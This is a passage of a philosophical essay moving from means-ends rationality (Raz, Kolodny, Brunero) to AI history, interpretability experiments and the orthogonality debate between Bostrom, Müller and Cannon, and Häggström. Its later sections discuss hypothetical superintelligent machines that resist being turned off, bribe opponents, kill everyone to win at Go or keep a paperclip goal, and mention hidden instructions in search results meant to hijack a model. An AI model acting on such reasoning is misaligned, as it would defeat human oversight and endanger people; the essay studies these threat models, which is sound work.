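Raz thought the search for an instrumental norm was a mistake. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), he held that reasons for means come from reasons for ends. Someone with an undefeated reason to do something has a reason to follow any one of the plans that would help him do it. A physician has a reason to fetch medicine because she has a reason to cure her patient, but the poisoner has no reason to fetch arsenic because he has no adequate reason to kill the don. Raz therefore thought that a separate norm about taking the means to whatever one intends would add nothing.

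Raz still thought the poisoner in his armchair was not functioning well. Blurred vision is likewise a sign that the eyes are not working properly, and good eyesight is useful because it generally helps people do what they have reason to do. But this doesn't give anyone a reason to see well on every occasion. Similarly, nothing would be gained if the poisoner's ability to plan recovered before six. The usual objection is that incoherence seems to call for a response in a way that blurred vision doesn't. If the poisoner noticed his situation, he would feel he had to either go or call off the murder.

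The replies to Raz included David Sobel's *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet* (2005) and Broome's *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*. The question in Broome's title applies to much more than means and ends. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs and that she has overcooked the eggs. Her beliefs are incoherent even though she isn't trying to achieve anything. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz's objections turned out to be special cases of broader doubts about coherence, which Niko Kolodny and others had explored.

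Kolodny doubted that anyone has a reason to be coherent as such. People can become coherent by changing the wrong attitude, as the poisoner would if he set off for the shop, so coherence does not necessarily make them more likely to do what they ought. Even if it is good to be disposed to coherence, it does not follow that there is a reason to be coherent on each occasion. A reason for coherence would also have to bear on beliefs and intentions at once, but evidence supports beliefs, while the value of doing something is usually what supports an intention.

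Several philosophers besides Bratman, who appealed to self-government, have tried to supply the missing reason. Jonathan Way pointed to waste, since the poisoner uses his attention to keep track of a murder he will not commit. The waste is real but small, and it would be much better for him to waste a month this way than to avoid the waste by buying arsenic. Alex Worsnip suggested that it is simply fitting for people who deliberate to treat incoherent combinations as off limits. That matches how deliberation feels, though someone who shares Kolodny's doubts will want to know why it is fitting.

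Kolodny argues that the demand only appears to have authority. When we tell the poisoner that he is being irrational, we are pointing out what he already thinks he has reason to do. If he believes he ought to kill the don, going to the shop will seem required to him, though he may be wrong. This accounts for much of the pressure that incoherent people feel. But suppose he knows he ought to abandon the murder, and at half past five he goes out to buy the arsenic anyway. By Kolodny's account this only makes things worse, because he is now acting against his own judgement. Yet his plan and his actions fit together better than they did at five.

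Kolodny also explored the idea that incoherent people have always made some mistake besides the incoherence itself. The poisoner has made one, because he should not intend the murder. But there may be no such mistake when an end is merely permissible. Suppose a shopper intends to take the left-hand one of two identical cans of beans, knows that he must reach for it and doesn't. Neither can was the wrong one to choose. Some philosophers answer that his choice gives him more reason to reach for that can than for the other. This is a very small case of bootstrapping, and much easier to accept than the poisoner's.

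### Plans that cannot succeed

On another approach, the poisoner's fault lies in his beliefs. Wallace's version runs roughly as follows. The poisoner believes that he doesn't intend to buy arsenic, and that he cannot kill the don unless he intends to buy it. He should therefore conclude that he cannot kill the don. But anyone who intends something believes it is possible, so he also believes that he can. His mistake is a contradiction among his beliefs, and we can identify it without assuming that he approves of the murder.

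This is an economical explanation, since everyone needs some account of contradictory beliefs anyway. It works less well if the poisoner hasn't noticed that he never formed the intention to go out. It also doesn't cover the closely related mistake of intending to dine in college tonight and also intending not to. To have both intentions, he need only believe that each is possible, and those beliefs are consistent.

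Brunero defended means-ends coherence in a 2020 book. On his account, a belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the person carries it out. If the poisoner is right that he needs to intend to buy arsenic now, the murder will not happen as long as he lacks that intention. So either his belief is false or his intention to murder will fail, whether or not he knows his own mind. The same is true of a physician who intends to cure a patient but will not fetch the only medicine, and we can see this without comparing the two goals.

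This seems the best account of what is wrong with the combination, but it is less clear that it gives the poisoner a reason to avoid the combination. Raz had observed that people puzzled by a paradox can have beliefs that are not all true even though there is no particular belief they ought to give up, so a guarantee that some attitude will fail may not always call for a change. The failure of the poisoner's intention is also the best thing that could happen. A defender of Brunero could say that an intention may be defective even when its failure is welcome, just as a trembling hand is a defect in a forger. But the forger's victims would have no reason to want his hand steadied, and it is doubtful that the forger has one either, apart from his wish to forge.

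### What a toxicologist could check

The dispute is about whether the poisoner is bound by the fact that arsenic would kill the don, not about the fact itself. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Kant's theory, treats the search for appropriate means as a theoretical question, because it concerns what is the case. A toxicologist could answer it for the poisoner without being on his side.

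| | Ought the poisoner to go to the shop? | Must we judge the murder to see that his attitudes clash? |
|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard | No, he ought to give up the murder | No, but we must know that he has committed himself to it |
| Hubin | Only in the sense that going would serve his ends | No |
| Broome | No, he ought to go or change his end or belief | No |
| Raz | No | No |
| Kolodny | No, though he may think so | No |
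| Brunero | No, he could equally give up the murder | No |

The arguments about bootstrapping, proper functioning and reasons for coherence all count against separation in authority, because they cast doubt on whether intending an end can by itself make the means binding. They do not affect separation in definition. Hubin's defence of the Humean view preserves the definition, but largely by using "ought" in a weaker sense.

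Korsgaard comes closest to undermining the definition as well, because she thinks that a person cannot have an end without regarding it as good. If Wallace is right, she is mistaken, but even if she is right, we only need to know what the poisoner regards as good, not whether it is good. A detective who found his notes could work out what he intended, see that his plan needed arsenic and wait for him outside the shop while hoping he would not come.

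## What goal-pursuing machines understand, 1957 to the present

A toxicologist can work out the means to an end she does not share. In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a computer program that did something similar for any end a person typed in. They called it the General Problem Solver, or GPS, and Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, gave an account of it the following year. GPS used a method called means-ends analysis, which resembles the way Aristotle's doctor reasons back from health to something he can do at once:

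1. Compare the present situation with the goal. If they match, stop.
2. If they do not, pick the most important difference between them.
3. Look up an operation that reduces differences of that kind.
4. If the operation is possible now, carry it out and return to step 1.
5. If it is not, set a new goal of reaching a situation in which it is possible, and pursue that goal in the same way.
6. If the new goal is no easier than the one it serves, drop it and try another operation.

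Suppose we know that a shop is open and that, if Ann is not serving, Ben is. We want GPS to prove that Ben or Ann is serving and that the shop is open. Let *R* stand for "the shop is open", *P* for "Ann is serving" and *Q* for "Ben is serving".

| What GPS has | Difference from the goal | What GPS does |
|---|---|---|
| *R* and (if not *P*, then *Q*) | The two halves are in the wrong order | Swaps the two sides of the "and" |
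| (If not *P*, then *Q*) and *R* | The first half has an "if" where the goal has an "or" | Replaces "if not *P*, then *Q*" with "*P* or *Q*" |
| (*P* or *Q*) and *R* | *P* and *Q* are in the wrong order | Swaps the two sides of the "or" |
| (*Q* or *P*) and *R* | None | Stops |

*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a teaching page, reproduces the well-known demonstration of GPS that these formulas come from. GPS went through sixteen goals to finish the proof. When it tried a rule that does not work on an "if", it set a new goal of removing the "if". It then dropped that goal as no easier, because removing the "if" was the difficulty it had started with.

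GPS set fifteen of the sixteen goals, but only as means to the first, which a person had typed in. People had also given it the rules, the differences to look for and a table showing which rule reduces which difference. GPS had no procedure for evaluating or revising its first goal. Whether a more capable machine could revise the goal it started with is a separate question.

The proof is functionally rational in Mannheim's sense, since every step serves the given goal and anyone who knows the rules can predict the next line. But GPS would have made the same moves if *R* had meant "the war has begun". It had no way to detect that Ben was on holiday, or that a proof was unnecessary for finding out who was behind the counter.

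### What a judge knows

Newell and Simon expected a great deal from programs like this, and in 1958 they predicted that machines would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked that ambition in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

Weizenbaum had been alarmed by his own program ELIZA, which he wrote in the mid-1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging whatever people typed. If someone typed "I am unhappy", it might ask how long they had been unhappy. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists thought such programs might one day treat patients. ELIZA had no information about unhappiness beyond a few word patterns, so Weizenbaum concluded that people credit machines with understanding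 on very little evidence.

He also drew on Horkheimer for a broader complaint about what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason. He objected to the belief that every human problem is a matter of calculation once someone has described it properly, not to calculating means. Suppose a judge has to sentence a woman who stole food for her children. A program could estimate which sentence would make her least likely to steal again, but the judge also has to decide how much prevention matters compared with mercy, or with fairness to the shopkeeper. If the court gives the program only the goal of preventing theft, it has already decided to put prevention first, perhaps without realizing it.

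John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum replied that people learn much of what they know about one another by having bodies, growing up in families and suffering losses, and that a machine without that history would not understand human concerns. He also argued that computers ought not to do certain work even if they could.

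The second reply doesn't depend on how well computers perform, so no later success can refute it. But it needs a reason, and Weizenbaum often returns to the first reply when he explains why a judge should be a person. He could have relied more on responsibility. The woman can appeal to a judge's conscience, and the public can hold him to account if he is cruel. That would justify keeping a human judge even if a program understood the woman's situation perfectly.

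Weizenbaum also noticed that large programs were becoming incomprehensible to the people who ran them. Many programmers had added to them over the years, some had left, and nobody could explain the results anymore. Mannheim had feared that only the organisers would understand the plan, but in Weizenbaum's example even the organisers no longer understand it.

### The man with the rulebook

The American philosopher John Searle disputed the claim that a computer running the right program would literally understand. He accepted the use of computers to study the mind, and said their main value there is that they give us "a very powerful tool" (quoted in Müller's *Philosophy of AI*).

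Searle had in mind programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Someone then asks the program whether he ate the hamburger. The answer is not stated in the story, but a good program replies that he did not.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines doing a program's work by hand. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room. People pass in sheets of Chinese writing, and he follows an English rulebook that lists which shapes to write in response to which others. Unknown to him, the sheets contain stories and questions. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Since a computer also only manipulates symbols by rule, Searle concludes that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

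According to the systems reply, Searle should have looked for understanding in the whole system, which includes the man, the rulebook, the sheets of paper and everything he has written on them. Similarly, a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single nerve cell in the speaker's brain does.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that one of the shapes means "hamburger". A defender can say that his head now contains two systems, an English speaker and a Chinese one, and that the first has no access to what the second understands. Searle finds this absurd, but his main evidence is that the man feels no understanding, and if there were a second system in his head, the man wouldn't feel its understanding. The thought experiment is stronger evidence that the man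 doesn't understand Chinese, which the systems reply grants, than that nothing does.

Mannheim's example of the soldier illustrates part of Searle's Chinese room argument, because the soldier's orderly, goal-directed behaviour does not prove that he has insight. But substantial rationality requires only insight into a situation and independent judgement. Mannheim did not ask what it is like to have that insight or how words come to have meaning, since he was writing about people and could take both for granted.

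Mannheim's test is easier to apply to a machine than Searle's, because insight shows in behaviour when the situation changes. The private, who lacks it, goes on lighting fires after the enemy has left. Suppose we tell the room that the customer had asked for a burnt hamburger and stormed out because his wife rang. If its answers change in the right way, through many such changes to the story, we have evidence that something in the room tracks how hunger, taste and temper are related. Searle would say that this is still only symbols, and he may be right about meaning and consciousness, but the room would have passed the first half of Mannheim's test. The second half, independent judgement, is harder to check, because we would also need to know how much of each answer the rulebook's author had worked out in advance.

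Some philosophers think no such test is needed to show that language models don't understand. Hooke, McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hermeneutics of Artificial Intelligence*, write that ChatGPT is "merely following rules", whereas human intelligence aims at truth. But in the first paper in that volume, Sebastian Rosengrün argues that every computer program, however complicated, reduces to rules. If following rules excludes understanding, then GPS, ChatGPT and all future programs lack it, and there is nothing left to investigate. Researchers who run experiments ask more narrowly whether a particular system has learned how the things in its subject are related, or only enough to do its task.

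### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learns to predict planets' positions also learns about this force.

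They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded each as a long list of positions. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next entry in the list. It had 109 million adjustable numbers and trained on 20 billion entries. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

Next they gave the network a little further training on a new task, to state the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is

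*F = G m₁m₂ / r²*

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A student who had worked out the orbits from this law would need only a few examples to see what the new question was about. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

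They repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The program found a different law in the network's answers for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these laws, force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)). Three of the five did not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that had received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

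That comparison is somewhat unfair because the transformer had to infer the masses from the positions. A light planet and a heavy one follow nearly the same path around the same sun. The heavy one also moves the sun more, but the researchers had rounded all positions to steps of roughly two million kilometres, and Jupiter moves our sun by less than that. The transformer may therefore have had little chance of learning each planet's mass. This could explain a law that gets the planet's mass wrong, but it is a less convincing explanation of laws that leave out distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

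Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network on 20 million games, written as lists of moves, and the networks' preferred next moves were legal about 90 per cent of the time. To see whether they had learned to keep track of the board, the researchers gave every board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained each network on a few examples. A network that thinks in terms of boards should do well on two measures:

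*respecting the board = probability of the same answer, given two games that lead to the same board*

*distinguishing boards = 1 − probability of the same answer, given two games that lead to different boards*

The scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. An otherwise identical network that had not been trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello improved the four other kinds of network on the first measure but made all five kinds worse on the second.

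The reason seems to be that two different boards can allow the same next moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards as identical. When the researchers used one network to reconstruct the board, it often put tiles in the wrong places, but the reconstructed board still allowed the right moves. The network had kept as much information about the board as its task required. Mannheim's private, who knows how many fires to light and when to leave, is in a similar position.

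These were small networks trained only on coordinates or moves, so the result does not show that no machine could find the law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment by Lemos and others in which a network of another design, with Newton's laws of motion built in, did recover it. It was still unclear why the transformer had failed when *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) took up the question. Current language models have also been trained on physics textbooks and can state Newton's law, but that does not show they can use it.

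### Reciting and rhyming

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests that gap between stating and using. The title refers to the fake villages that Prince Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to complete such a poem, the model picks a word that does not rhyme. When the researchers then ask whether the word rhymes, the model answers that it does not.

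Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test people's understanding of a subject with only a few of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to reveal the mistake. They call a set of questions a keystone if any person who answers all of them correctly must have understood the concept. A machine has Potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still has the concept wrong. If machines can do this, a mark high enough to show that a person understands a concept doesn't show that a machine does.

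They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40 per cent of the time both when producing an example that met certain conditions and when editing one. The published failure rate for recognising examples is 55 per cent, but the researchers doubled the error rate on this task so that random guessing, which is wrong half the time, would score 100 per cent. The models were actually wrong in about 27 or 28 per cent of cases.

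The conclusion depends on the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. This is plausible for rhyme schemes but much less so for game theory, where many students can define an equilibrium but fail to find one, or for Shakespearean sonnets, since most people who can define one would struggle to write one. People may therefore fail in some of the same ways as the model. The rhyming example is stranger because the model could explain the scheme and judge whether two words rhyme, but did not combine these abilities when it chose the word.

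All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may fail at different rates. The results hint that better reasoning does not remove the problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 model by training an earlier version of V3 to work through problems at length. Judging by the published failure rates, R1 was better than V3 at recognising examples (47 per cent against 57), no better at producing them (39 against 38), and worse at editing them (52 against 36).

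### Swapping a spider for an ant

*Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper on the use of language models in business strategy, attributes such lapses to the way the models work. Training teaches them which words tend to follow others, so they are very good at expressing what people have often written, but the paper denies that they genuinely understand concepts. Its description of the training is fair, but how a system learned does not tell us what it learned. The system's performance may not tell us either, since nobody could have known from the transformer's excellent predictions in the orbit experiment that it lacked a law of gravity. To find out whether a language model uses concepts, it helps to examine its internal workings.

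Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to do this. Its 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced hidden reasoning steps and the planning of rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to *J-Space* (2026). The company went further in July 2026 with Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

A language model passes each word through a stack of layers, and at every layer it represents the word as a long list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues asked what effect a small change to those numbers has on what the model will say, either next or later on. If *h* stands for the list of numbers, they calculated

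*J = average of (change in h at the final layer, for this word or a later one) ÷ (small change in h at a middle layer)*

over a thousand texts. The average matters because it picks out what a pattern of numbers generally disposes the model to say, and not what it happened to lead to in one text. The result gives every word in the model's vocabulary its own direction among the numbers. Researchers can then measure how strongly the "spider" direction is present at some point, or exchange it for another.

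Researchers gave a model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but the "spider" direction was strong in the model's middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with the "ant" direction and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such sentences, this kind of swap produced the answer matching the new concept 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 70 per cent in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

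The animal seems to have been a real step on the way to the answer, and the effect of the "spider" direction doesn't seem to come from a little "8" mixed into it. When the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the numbers directly, swapping the animals worked at an earlier stage of the processing, before the model had computed a number.

They also found some planning. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The "fight" direction was already present at the start of the second line. When they replaced it with the "light" direction, the line ended with "morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the choice of the word before it. This is means-end reasoning on a very small scale. GPT-4o failed at this kind of task in the Potemkin study, but one good couplet from a newer model is not a repeat of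 that study.

The orbit network had a different law for every sample. To test whether a language model has reusable concepts, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap inside the model, replacing "France" with "China", for sentences about the country's capital, language and continent. The answers changed to those for China. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the correct new answer 76 times, and 101 times when they doubled its strength. Countries worked best and numbers worst. This is good evidence of reusable concepts, but even the stronger swap failed in nearly half the trials, either because the model computed the answer another way or because the method failed to find the concept.

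Another experiment, reported in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), bears directly on Mannheim's distinction. Researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when they had the model continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a broader test, they suppressed the ten strongest word directions at each point. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions, but when they did this across enough layers, it could answer hardly any questions that needed an unspoken step. The paper compares this with the difference between adjusting your posture and planning where to go shopping. A reader could not tell from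 the fluent Spanish alone which kind of processing had produced it.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models experience anything, although some headlines announced that Anthropic had found consciousness. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) describe several close similarities to the human brain. For Mannheim's test, it matters more that Gurnee and colleagues' method reveals a list of concepts but not how the model connects them. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show that the model represents the legs as belonging to the spider. The exchanges suggest that it does, since they change the answer in the right way. But they mostly concern facts that people have written down many times, whereas Vafa's network had to find a law that nobody had told it.

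The same method gives some evidence about independent judgement. When a model read computer code that contained an error, or search results containing hidden instructions meant to hijack it, words for the problem appeared among its concepts although the text mentioned no problem. A soldier who noticed, without being asked, that his orders named the wrong crossroads would show some of the independent judgement Mannheim had in mind, and would show more if he then told someone or stopped.

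### Strange behaviour and strange beliefs

A model that explains a rhyme scheme, breaks it and then points out the break may seem irrational. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) compare this puzzle with one social scientists have long faced in studying other cultures. They argue that the pragmatic and pluralist approaches developed in that work can help us decide when to call a model's behaviour irrational and when to explain it by something other than reasons.

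The best-known case concerns the Azande of central Africa, whom the British anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard studied in the 1920s. They believed that a man inherits witchcraft from his father. The men of a clan all descend from one ancestor through their fathers, so it seems to follow that if one of them is a witch, they all are. The Azande did not accept this conclusion, and they were not troubled when Evans-Pritchard pointed out the contradiction. He called their indifference irrational.

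*Zande Sorites* (2014) gives a more charitable reading, comparing his argument with the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so we can argue step by step that a single grain is a heap. Nobody accepts that conclusion, and we do not call people irrational for rejecting it, even though hardly anyone can say which step was wrong. The Azande may have been equally sensible in refusing to follow a long chain of inheritance to an absurd conclusion.

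Charitable interpretation goes too far if an interpreter may credit people with any belief or wish that makes their behaviour look reasonable, because then nobody is ever irrational. In the fruit example, every guest was consistent once an observer could invent a new rule of manners for each choice. Weber avoided this problem by working out what a trader would have done without fear, then using fear to explain why the trader's actual behaviour differed. When a language model departs from the rational course, the difference may have a cause that never affected a trader or a Zande.

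Earlier language models often miscounted the letters in a word. This may be because they receive text in chunks of several letters, so a ten-letter word may reach them as two or three units. We could also suppose that the model has an odd idea of what counts as a letter, or that it wants to please a user who seems to expect a certain number. Typing the word with a space between the letters should improve the count if the chunks are the cause, but should make no difference if the model has an odd idea of letters.

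## Whether a machine's intelligence constrains its goals, 2007 to the present

The General Problem Solver could not reconsider the goal that a person had typed in. A far more capable machine, one that understood people well enough to run a hospital, might notice that some goals are not worth having and drop them. Whether it would do so depends partly on what "capable" means.

### A score for any agent

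In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence that applies to people, animals and machines. They condensed a collection of informal definitions into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then needed a way to give an agent its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one, and explaining it in words would fail even with a dog. They therefore used rewards, as animal trainers do.

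In their scheme, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and receives a reward only for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time.

An agent's universal intelligence is

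*Υ(π) = sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *π* | The agent, described by how likely it is to take each action, given everything that has happened so far |
| *μ* | An environment, described by how likely it is to send each observation and reward |
| *E* | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
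| *V*(*π*, *μ*) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
| *K*(*μ*) | The complexity of the environment, which is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it |
| *Υ*(*π*) | The agent's score |

The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) gives simple environments more weight, halving the weight for each extra binary digit in the shortest program that computes the environment. Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents that try simple explanations first. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

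Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5, so that their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent with an expected reward of 0.5 in the first and 0.8 in the second scores 0.5/8 + 0.8/32 = 0.0875. An agent with an expected reward of 0.8 in the first and 0 in the second scores higher, at 0.1. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, since no program can work out *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter offered a definition and left a practical test for later.

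The definition assumes that intelligence and goals are separate, because the reward comes from the environment. If the coin game rewarded wrong guesses, the best policy would be to guess no heads or two heads, which is wrong three quarters of the time. This version needs only a slightly different program, so it has nearly the same weight as the original. An agent would score higher by switching policy, and a belief that correct guesses are better would not raise its score. If an environment rewarded poisoning people, an agent that refused would score lower. Like expected utility theory, the formula therefore defines skill without ranking goals, but it is not evidence about which goals real minds would have.

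Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence fits some agents badly. They grant that in a narrow sense their agents all have the same goal, which is reward. The formula measures how well an agent would serve whoever controls the rewards, so a brilliant machine whose only goal was to count grains of sand would score poorly in most environments, unless earning reward helped it count sand.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that no definition of intelligence can be neutral. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like health. Anyone who defines it has to decide which performances are worth counting. OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, for example, refers to economically valuable work, which leaves out much that people value. Legg and Hutter made such a choice when they preferred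 adaptable agents to specialists. But a system can score well on a measure without sharing the values that led people to choose it.

*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) makes a different criticism, that AI researchers often equate rationality with maximising utility. It argues that if maximising utility is the standard of good conduct, nobody could act rationally but unethically. But in decision theory, utility only represents what someone prefers, so Kant's poisoner can maximise his utility and still act very badly. The article's conclusion would follow if "utility" meant the general good, as it does for utilitarians.

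### More or less any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the assumption that reasoning about means is separate from the choice of goals into an explicit claim about possible minds. He called it the orthogonality thesis, after axes that meet at right angles. It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". An extremely intelligent machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine with such a goal than one with human values.

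The phrase "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind has a goal only if the goal is connected to its decisions, and that connection may require some intelligence. A mind that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom also restricts the word "intelligence" to "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This lets him avoid several old disputes. He does not have to decide whether Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays is irrational, because such a man could still plan superbly. He can also allow that some moral facts move anyone who fully comprehends them, since a superb planner might lack whatever faculty full comprehension requires. He notes that Hume's view of motivation would support the thesis but is not necessary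 for it. For example, even if beliefs could sometimes move an agent by themselves, a strong enough desire might still outweigh them.

These moves make the thesis hard to refute, partly because they weaken its claim. The thesis matters for real machines only if great skill in planning does not bring the missing faculty with it. A machine that ran a paperclip company would have to foresee strikes, so it would need to know what its workers considered fair. Bostrom's defenders can reply that it could know this without caring about it. That is plausible, because con artists understand trust very well and still abuse it, but they are not superhuman planners, so their example cannot settle what such a planner would be like.

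The thesis also does not address which combinations are likely. In a footnote, Bostrom says it does not imply that giving a superintelligent machine any particular goal would be easy. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend only the claim that a combination is possible, then proceed as though they had shown that hostile machines are probable.

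### Two senses of "intelligence"

Bostrom's restricted use of the word is the target of Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They state the usual argument that AI threatens humanity's survival as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk for humanity.

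They think the first premise is about general intelligence, meaning abilities that exceed ours in virtually every domain that matters, while the second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason in the service of a given goal. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow. If it means general intelligence in both, the second premise becomes doubtful, because reasoning about ethics is one of the domains that matter. A generally superintelligent machine would be better at it than we are, and might see that people are worth more than paperclips.

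Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a superintelligent machine that wants to win at the board game Go. Believers in the risk expect it to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They do not expect it to realise that killing everyone is bad or that it is better to keep promises. Müller and Cannon ask why its insight should be limited in this way. They see four possible answers. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied to each in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which defends the argument for existential risk.

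| What might be true of an intelligent agent | Häggström's reply |
|---|---|
| It is unable to reflect on its goals | No, because a superintelligent agent can do whatever thinking we can |
| It is able to reflect on them but would not | It sometimes would, though nobody knows how often |
| It would reflect but never revise them | Largely true, apart from special cases |
| It would revise them but not act on the new ones | No, because a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

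His last reply resembles the account of ends that Korsgaard attributed to Hume, and it implies that a machine cannot fail at its own goal. But a machine's behavior matters more than what we call its goal to someone who wants to know whether it is dangerous.

His defence depends on the third reply. Suppose the paperclip machine evaluates whether preserving ecosystems would be better. It needs a standard for "better", and its goal while deciding is still to make paperclips, so it compares how many paperclips each choice would lead to. Since a machine devoted to ecosystems would make very few, the paperclip machine keeps its old goal. Bostrom had described the same tendency, and noted that it applies only to final goals, since a machine will readily change its means when it learns something new.

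The exceptions also follow from the machine's present goal. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that orders the paperclip machine to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The stronger machine will destroy it and every paperclip it can find if it refuses, but will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The paperclip machine works out that obeying would yield more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Like Schmidtz's Kate, who became devoted to surgery because she wanted a career, it has acquired a new final end by reasoning about means.

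He thinks the Go machine would treat moral claims the same way. It could understand that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments or reduces the amount of pleasure in the world, and reply that it cares only about winning at Go. This seems right for a machine with such a definite goal.

The reply's implications are less clear for a machine whose goal is vague. Someone might tell a household robot to look after the family. To decide whether that includes telling the parents about their daughter's secret boyfriend, the robot has to work out what looking after people involves, and its present goal does not specify this. Häggström treats people's changing goals as a sign that they are confused about what they want. But the woman who left the army and worked out what she meant by a satisfying career was not confused about a precise goal that she already had. If capable machines start with goals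 as vague as hers, they will have more room to revise them than the paperclip machine does.

Häggström also sees a weakness in his reasoning. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why so intelligent a machine could not recognise, by some more fundamental measure, that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine which changed its goal on those grounds would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He now concedes that this is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of that kind. The assumption would be false if three things were all true:

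- There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone wants.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any such agent that knows them is moved to act on them.

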